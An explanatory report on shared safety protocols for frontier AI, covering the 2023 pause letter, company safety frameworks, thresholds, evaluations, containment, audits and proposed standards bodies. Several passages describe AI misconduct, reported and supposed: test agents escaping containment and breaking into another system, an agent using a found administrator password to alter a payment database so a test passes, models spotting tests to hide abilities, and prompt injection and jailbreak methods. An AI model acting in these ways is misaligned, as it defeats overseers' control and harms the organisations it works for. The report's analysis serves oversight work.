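# Shared safety protocols for AI, independent expert oversight, and whether AI systems can be fully secure

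## What are shared AI safety protocols, and what does "secure" mean?

Shared AI safety protocols are sets of rules that several companies all follow when building, testing and running advanced AI systems. The best-known call for them is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 to all AI laboratories. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than 30,000 people had signed it by that September.

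The signatories asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would together write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

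No such pause followed. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. The idea returned in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back tools for slowing development, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. That summer, OpenAI also paused parts of its own work after its agents escaped a test environment, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

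### The standard of proof

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the level of certainty a criminal court needs to convict. In a footnote to the letter, the institute claimed "ample legal precedent" for its standard, but the one example it gave there is much weaker. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, only recommends that AI systems "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety risk.

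"Unreasonable risk" concerns how much danger remains, while "reasonable doubt" concerns how sure anyone can be about that danger. Hardly anyone doubts that motorcycles are very dangerous, for example, but a new drug may be harmless and still leave plenty of doubt until someone has run the trials. When the OECD revised its principle in 2024, it added security risks to safety risks and kept the word "unreasonable".

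The letter also says, in a passage that is easier to apply, that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must increase with the size of the potential effects. Read alongside that passage, the courtroom phrase makes most sense as a demand for strong proof that the remaining risk is acceptable. This fits how engineers use the word "safe". WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of standards terms, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", so a product can count as safe even if it occasionally hurts someone.

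The institute answered some objections nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause would cover only the largest training runs and would not affect other research or products already on the market. The institute wrote that most researchers accept the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold of computation. It hoped that rival companies would use the pause to coordinate, and it conceded that the whole programme would take longer than six months. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed to prohibit some of them and wrote rules for the rest. In the FAQ, the institute did not define "beyond a reasonable doubt" or say who would decide whether a protocol had met that standard.

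### From training data to a working agent

Most of the debate about protocols concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes the steps in developing such a model, and rules could apply at each one.

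Developers begin by collecting a huge number of examples, largely from the internet, and cleaning them. At this stage they can already remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between these units are numbers called weights. Whenever the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and this scale makes it the natural target for a threshold like the one in the institute's FAQ. The result is a base model, which is in effect a very large file of weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

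During post-training, developers refine the base model with further examples and with rewards and penalties for its outputs. They use this stage to make the model refuse harmful requests, and they alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

A model does little on its own, so developers build a system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can also include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line and lets it work through a task over many steps. A model with such tools is an AI agent. The same model can be used in a chat window and in an agent with access to a company's servers, but a safety test of the chat window would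 reveal very little about the risk to the servers.

A developer can use an AI system inside the company, sell access to it over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. A rule that applies only from public release misses everything the developer does with the system in-house, which is why Brundage and colleagues want outside checks to cover internal use. Developers also monitor and update their systems after release. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an outsider's finding that was correct on the day of the test can therefore become misleading within days or weeks.

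### One rule in six forms

People use "protocol", "standard", "framework", "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" almost interchangeably in debates about AI. One rule for testing coding agents illustrates how these terms differ. A coding agent is a frontier model with a command line and a set of files, which writes programs, runs them and corrects its errors. The rule is that during testing the agent must have no way to reach any computer outside the test environment. Engineers call such technical limits containment.

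Suppose one developer puts this rule into its safety framework, the document that explains how it will handle severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer chooses the rule's wording and exceptions, and it can rewrite both.

To test whether the containment holds, its engineers give the agent 1,000 programming tasks in the closed environment, some of them much easier with internet access, and count the outside connections. This is an evaluation, a test of what a system can do or tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the main weakness of such tests, which is that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Models also distinguish test settings from real use more often than they used to, which can allow a dangerous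 ability to go undetected.

If three rival developers adopt the same rule, run the same 1,000 tasks and accept the same duty to stop work and warn one another if an agent gets out, they have a shared safety protocol. Customers can then compare the three results, which they could not do when each developer devised its own test.

A protocol needs only the consent of those who follow it. A standard needs more. In the definition of the International Organization for Standardization, which HL7 UK reproduces, it is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body" for common and repeated use. A committee that turned the containment rule into a standard would have to settle what the three companies could leave vague: whether looking up an internet address already counts as a connection, how many tasks are enough, what records to keep. (For frontier models the recognised body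 is itself still a proposal; Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an international one in 2026, as Gold reported.)

An audit starts from the developer's claim that no agent made a connection in 1,000 runs. Outside experts read the network logs, inspect the test environment's settings, interview the engineers and repeat some of the runs. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. They insist on evaluation as well because a claim can be true but uninformative. If a company says only that it thought about safety before release, an auditor can confirm the statement, but the public learns nothing useful from it. Auditors can measure a company against its own framework, a protocol, a standard or a law, so they need not write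 the rules themselves. Another problem, which financial auditors call the "expectations gap", is that the public takes an audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, while the auditor's mandate is narrower.

Certification gives buyers the yes-or-no answer they often want, whereas an audit report may be long and reach a mixed verdict. The UK technology department's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes certification as an independent body's attestation, after testing, that a product, service, organisation or person has met objective standards. For the coding agent, this would be a certificate of containment, which could only exist once there was a standard to certify against. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to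 mature in the sectors reviewed. Given that experience, the open letter's signatories were optimistic to want a "robust auditing and certification ecosystem" in the same months as the protocols.

### Three things "secure" can mean

Safety and security overlap, but safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, whatever the cause. Security is narrower because it presupposes that something is working against the protections. Brundage and colleagues define it as protection of the AI system, its infrastructure and its data against unauthorised access, theft, manipulation or disruption, including attempts to hijack the system. For AI agents, it makes sense to widen the definition so that a secure system keeps its protections when someone, or the system itself, works against them. Suppose a bank has bought the coding agent and put it to work on its payment software. When its managers ask whether the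 agent is secure, they could have quite different dangers in mind.

They may be worried about theft and tampering. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it on his own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can train away its refusals. A saboteur on the developer's staff might alter the model so that it puts a hidden weakness into every payment program it writes. The defences are largely those that protect any valuable file, such as access controls, encryption and background checks on staff.

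Or they may fear that outsiders will use an intact agent to do harm. A criminal with an ordinary account could ask it for malicious software and, if it refuses, reword the request or split it into innocent-looking pieces. An input that gets past the safeguards this way is called a jailbreak. An attacker without an account can hide an instruction in the documentation of a free code library. When the bank's agent reads the documentation as part of its work, it may follow the instruction and send out the bank's passwords. This is called prompt injection, and it requires no mistake by the bank and no tampering with the weights.

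The remaining danger can arise without an attacker. A programmer at the bank asks the agent to make a failing test pass. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in to the live payment database and changes the records until the test passes. Nobody authorised this, but the agent has completed the task and may even have done well by the measure used in training. Brundage and colleagues call such conduct "unintended system behavior" and treat it as a matter of safety. It is also a matter of security when an agent gets around the barriers meant to contain it, as two OpenAI test models did in 2026 when they left their laboratory environment and broke into another company's system.

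A developer can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, protecting the weights from theft does not stop an attack through an instruction hidden in a code library. But a failure of one kind can lead to the others. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and an agent that exceeds its authority inside the developer's network is well placed to copy the weights out.

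### No known failure, very rare failure, impossible failure

Claims of security also differ in strength. In the containment test, the engineers ran 1,000 tasks and saw no connection to the outside, so they can truthfully report no known failure. The strength of that evidence depends on who looked, how hard and how recently. If the agent escapes an average of once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 independent runs will find no escapes about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). A million customer runs a day under the same conditions would produce about 100 escapes a day.

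"Failure is very rare" is a claim about that underlying rate, and it needs far more evidence than a test with no failures. It also needs to specify the conditions, since a rate measured on ordinary programming tasks applies only to such tasks. Attackers search for the one input that works and can then reuse it, so a jailbreak that random testing would turn up once in a billion attempts may succeed every time for someone who knows it.

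Measurement alone cannot establish that failure is impossible. DSIT lists performance testing, which compares a system with set numerical requirements or benchmarks, separately from formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies some requirement. A proof covers only the requirement it addresses. For example, engineers might prove that the program filtering the agent's network traffic forwards data only to addresses on an approved list. That proof would not rule out the agent sending a stolen password to an approved address, or a fault in the chip on which the filter runs.

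A company that calls its coding agent secure could thus be making any of nine claims, one for each pairing of a danger with a degree of strength. It might mean "As far as we know, nobody has stolen the weights", which a careful company may well be justified in saying. It might also mean "No hidden instruction can ever make the agent leak a password", which is a far more ambitious claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses reliability in general, current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. For those uses, they fall short even of "very rare". The open letter's standard also belongs at that level if it is read as a demand for strong evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, since it does not require that failure be impossible.

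## What would the protocols have to contain?

Much of the material for a shared protocol already exists in the companies' own safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had safeguards for release, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the protection of model weights, nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards), and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing models at their full ability. Without that commitment, the test results that the other elements rely on may understate what the models can do.

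The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers have been able to sign since 2025, comes closer to a shared protocol because every signatory accepts the same text. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments: to write a framework, identify risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, take safety measures, take security measures, report on each model, allocate responsibility, report serious incidents and keep records. Each signatory still defines its own risk levels, so thresholds can differ between companies.

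### A list of dangers

A developer first asks how its model could cause severe harm, drawing on what specialists in biology, computer security and other fields know about attackers and accidents. The result is a set of threat models, which are plausible routes from one of the model's capabilities to a catastrophe. Under the EU code, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of human control over a model. The companies' lists overlap most on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of their successors.

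A protocol sets thresholds and tests only for the dangers it lists. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI systems and one for automated research. It has no row for cyberattacks, although the company's Mythos model had by then found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic keeps separate documents for its legal duties, so it may well apply a cyber threshold elsewhere. But a rival that wanted to match the policy would find no threshold for hacking ability in it.

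There is also no agreement on how severe a harm must be to count as "catastrophic". California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the term for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Anthropic uses it for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Developers who adopted California's definition would have to set thresholds for many more abilities.

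### One danger, several thresholds

Next, the developer decides what level of ability is too high. The thresholds in this table come from METR's comparison, except for Anthropic's, which are from version 3.4 of its policy.

| Company | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | AI doubles the pace of progress, or models could replace all research staff at competitive cost |
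| OpenAI ("High" level) | The model gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model is worth a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources to do additional harm on a severe scale | AI accelerates progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| Amazon | The model enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, with help beyond that of public tools | The model replaces human researchers and fully automates development |
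| xAI | The system answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions | None listed |

Most of the weapons thresholds sound alike but use different baselines. Suppose that in a few years free tools already give a novice good instructions for making a known pathogen. Amazon would judge that a new model that does the same adds nothing, because it compares the model with whatever is public, while OpenAI would judge that it adds a great deal, because it compares the model with what was available in 2021. With a moving baseline, the total danger can keep growing while no single release crosses a threshold. xAI instead measures how often the finished system answers, so a model that has the dangerous knowledge but usually refuses to share it passes.

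Anthropic and OpenAI set different numerical thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a model generation in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic could be over its threshold while OpenAI was still below "Critical".

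Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) defined one as a model's ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company clarified the threshold in April, revised it in July and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), having received extensive non-public data from Anthropic for the review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

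Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, the company gave its uncertain view that this model had not met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. However, an auditor would find it hard to check a forecast. The EU code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. A protocol could add that unclear results count as crossing the threshold.

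### Evaluations

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers run tests on a particular version of it and compare the results with the limit. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do. Someone who lets the model reason step by step, try ten times and submit its best answer will usually record a higher score than someone who asks once. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that some of its tests in the first year lacked such basic techniques. In one domain, the tests were also not designed to show whether a model was below the threshold by the safety margin that its policy required.

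Even careful testing may not settle whether a model's risk is high or low. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that its staff could run quickly. When it announced the February revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models have been released by the time one finishes. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards despite this uncertainty.

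Developers also have to decide when to test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. In 2024 the company kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the interval to six months of post-training improvements. The fourfold trigger matters if training speeds up, because a calendar interval alone could then skip a generation of models. The interval covers a model that stays the same size while its developer gives it new tools.

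### Safeguards for release

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer needs safeguards that match the danger. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards for models that could help with weapons: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that looks for patterns of misuse, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's staff describe such measures in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and an internal body must approve the case before release.

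The hard part is deciding how much protection is enough. xAI will release a system if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, a threshold an auditor could check in an afternoon. But attackers can rephrase a refused question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Real attempts are not independent, and a single answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a low failure rate per question offers less protection than it seems to.

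Anthropic has moved away from lists of required controls. Its early policies had them, but it now considers them "overly rigid" for future models. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers cannot reliably get round the safeguards. This allows for new techniques, whereas a list written in 2023 would now be out of date. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. Companies that share a protocol would therefore also need to agree on who judges the arguments.

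### Protection of weights

All these safeguards assume that only the developer is running the model. To protect the weights from theft, the developer has to decide which attackers to defend against. The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, at level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and at level 3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders. At level 4 it can stop routine operations by the most capable institutions, chiefly the intelligence services of leading states, and at level 5 their top-priority operations. According to Anthropic, RAND described level 5 as "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

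On this scale, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that helps with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for one that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that can automate it. It says the whole field would have to adopt level 4. Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for the most serious weapons threshold and for automated research, but it does not promise to reach that level on its own.

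Other companies use similar labels for different levels of security. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a "security level 2" at which even state-sponsored thieves should be highly unlikely to get the weights, while RAND's level 2 is much weaker. xAI names no level and claims protection against "a motivated non-state actor". A buyer who compared only the numbers could easily be misled, which is a good reason to put a single scale in the protocol.

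A company can also narrow its own rule. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only those working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak available to many users was the more likely route to a weapon, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, but no rival or outside body had to agree to the change.

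### Containment and internal use

Containment should come before most of this, because a model can do damage while it is still in training. The developer lists the connections that a training or test environment needs, blocks the rest and logs every attempt to get through. Containment is not one of METR's nine elements, though some companies may cover it under security. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does include sections on sandboxing during training and evaluations, weight security, and the review of code changes.

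Unlike the rules for release, containment rules must be applied before testers know how capable a model is. To measure how well it can break into computers, they must give it hacking tools and let it try. If they design the containment for the ability they expect, a more capable model may escape, as OpenAI's test models did in 2026. It would be safer to contain every new model as though it had already crossed the next threshold, and to relax the limits once the results are in.

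The same gap can appear when the company's own staff start using the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Google DeepMind requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that can accelerate AI research. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use. Anthropic's advice to the industry goes further, recommending controls on internal tools that would bind even a chief executive, but only for models that can automate research.

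Anthropic also introduced a waiting period in 2026. For 14 days, a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on research into future models, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical report on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wants the US Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is short for humans to study a model in depth, since Anthropic's policy gives outside experts 30 days just to comment on one of its risk reports.

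### Incidents, stopping and who decides

When one company discovers that something has gone wrong, the protocol has to ensure that others are warned. Under the EU code, a developer that learns its model was involved in an incident must send the authorities a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. METR's nine elements do not include incident reporting. Anthropic's policy has a procedure for employees who suspect that the company is breaking its own rules. If they are right and there is a material safety risk, the company will tell its board and "may" tell the public.

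Such deadlines start only when the developer notices an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. An agent that probes an outside server without getting in may also not count as an incident, although rivals running similar tests would want to know about it the same day. A protocol could require reports of these near misses, at least to the other companies.

A condition for stopping should name the event that triggers it, the action the company will take, and what would allow work to resume. Meta's framework has the first two. The company will stop development if a model reaches the critical level and it cannot reduce the risk. Signatories of the EU code agree to go ahead only if they have judged the risks acceptable. In both cases, the company that would lose money by stopping also decides whether the condition applies. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that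 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

Somebody therefore needs the authority to stop a project even when the chief executive disagrees, and outsiders need to know who it is. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approve decisions on models together. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing out that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also agree. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommended ending that power. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release if the executives object.

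### How the frameworks scored

The institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Four indicators concern safety frameworks: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each domain from A to F against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

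Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B−. OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each got an F. None of these last four has published a full framework. The reviewers mainly criticized the leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides.

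The grades are informed opinion, and other experts might weigh the same evidence differently. The institute also has its own position. It organised the 2023 pause letter and consulted Stuart Russell, who sat on the panel, about that letter. The specific complaints are more useful for a protocol than the grades, because drafters can turn the complaints into clauses.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge

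A company may drop a strict rule that no other company follows, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic removed that promise in its revision of 24 February 2026.

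Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If a careful company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. The company also said in its announcement that test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It could have kept the promise by defining those safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

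A moderate rule that all developers follow can reduce risk more than a complete stop by one of them. Suppose five developers each run a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops entirely, that chance falls to 7.8%. If all five instead adopt a common rule that halves their individual risks, it falls to 4.9%.

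But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody stops. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others may have relied on. He also reports the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision and thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

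Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor who has or will soon have one can contain the risk. Neither case covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is probably the situation that worries people most. Anthropic would otherwise have to guess what its rivals were doing, but a shared protocol with outside audits could provide the evidence that the second case requires.

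A company can slow down without having promised to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had taken voluntary steps towards the legislation he was proposing, though he still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. These included delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic set the length of the delay itself, and Google, which Freedom Bunker noted had released four frontier models since mid-October, was not obliged to wait.

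### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose that three companies agree on a protocol with the clause "Developers shall carry out adequate testing before release." An auditor who thinks the testing was poor can say so, but the company can reply that it considered the testing adequate, and the clause gives no way to settle the dispute. It leaves open which model the developer tests, for what, how hard and by when, and what follows from a bad result. A version for biological weapons might read as follows, with numbers invented for the example:

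> The developer runs the common biology test at least 14 days before anyone outside the training and testing teams can use a new model. It tests both the version it plans to release and a copy trained not to refuse. Testers switch off all filters, allow ten attempts per question and give the model every tool that the product will have. If either version answers more than 40% of the questions correctly, or if the test is incomplete, nobody outside those teams gets access until the safeguards for that threshold are working. The safety officer signs the result, and the developer keeps the logs and a digital fingerprint of both versions for five years.

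An auditor can now compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model on the company's servers. The access records give the date of the first outside use, and the logs show how many attempts the testers allowed. If that first use was on day 12, the company has breached the clause, however good its tests were. The clause also covers the company's own staff, so the company cannot avoid it by calling a wide internal rollout "research".

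Anthropic has shown that such precision works. In a review of its first year, it reported finishing one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The delay was harmless, and the company could report it as a shortfall only because the rule contained a number. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. That may have been sensible, but under a shared protocol the other companies would have had to agree to the change.

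Goals can be precise as well. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many ways past its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and names the report that would determine whether the goal had been met. The company declared the goal complete in October. An outsider could check the date, but the comparison depended on Anthropic's own judgement of what was "more substantial in aggregate", the phrase it used.

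A precise clause can also be too lenient. xAI's framework allows release if a model lies in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Any auditor could apply that rule, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The 40% threshold in the rewritten clause is also its most important part and the hardest to justify. Someone would have to show that models below it give a novice little real help, and each of the three companies would have reason to prefer a threshold its own next model can meet.

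## Which expert bodies could write them?

Anyone who sets a figure such as the 40% threshold in the biology clause has to understand frontier models and should not have a product that depends on that figure. Few people meet both conditions, because many specialists work for the companies that train the models. Five kinds of body have written such rules or offered to write them.

| Kind of author | Who sits on it | Who pays | How long a text takes | Who can overrule it |
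|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chairs (EU code of practice) | 13 experts, who hear from nearly 1,000 participants | The European Commission | Nine months | The Commission |
| Industry self-regulator (planned in the US) | Not settled; the candidates include former officials, investors and researchers | Probably the member companies | Unknown | No government body, under the current plan |
| Government institutes (UK, US and others) | Researchers on the state's payroll | Taxpayers | Weeks to months for guidance | Ministers |
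| Formal standards bodies (ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC) | Experts sent by national standards bodies | Mostly the experts' employers | About three years | The national members, by vote |
| International body | Government delegates | Member states | Months for a declaration, many years for a treaty | Any state that stays out |

These times are for very different kinds of documents. Governments can agree on a declaration within months because it leaves out nearly everything that a standards committee argues about.

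### Independent chairs: how the EU code came about

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it leaves most of the details to a code of practice. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the code. They divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

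Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, which opened with a plenary on 30 September 2024. They included developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil-society groups. The chairs published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, and collected comments after each one. Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft. The chairs then rewrote the text without needing the participants' consent, which is probably why such a large group could finish. They delivered the final code on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

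Meta refused to sign the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Google signed the whole code but warned that it could slow the development of AI in Europe.

Civil-society groups objected that the third draft had made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained that the big developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings.

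The complaint about access is hard to dismiss. The chairs needed to learn from developers how testing works in practice, but they could have done so in meetings with published minutes. It is less clear whether the developers also shaped the outcome. The dangers that every signatory must consider are similar to those the companies' own frameworks already covered, as one would expect if the companies had captured the process. But several of the chairs came from the research field that studies these dangers, so they may well have chosen the same list without lobbying.

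The chairs also had legal backing. If they had failed to agree on an adequate text, the Commission could have written binding rules itself, and a developer that rejects the code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. If equally qualified experts had published the same document without that backing, Meta would not have been the only company to ignore it. The arrangement is weaker on updating the code, because the chairs' work ended with the final text, leaving the AI Office to arrange any revision as models change.

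### A self-regulator on Wall Street's model

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models before release. AI companies would fund it, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis argued that most of the money would have to come from industry because the body would need first-rate specialists and a great deal of computing power. He ran Google's AI work at the time, but gave up that role in August and is now the chair of Google DeepMind (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

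His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises nearly everything FINRA does, so the industry is not simply policing itself.

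The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member of FINRA. FINRA generally has to submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. The SEC can also change existing rules and inspect FINRA itself. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the case.

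Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked on such a body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they began talking before Dario Amodei called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

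*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

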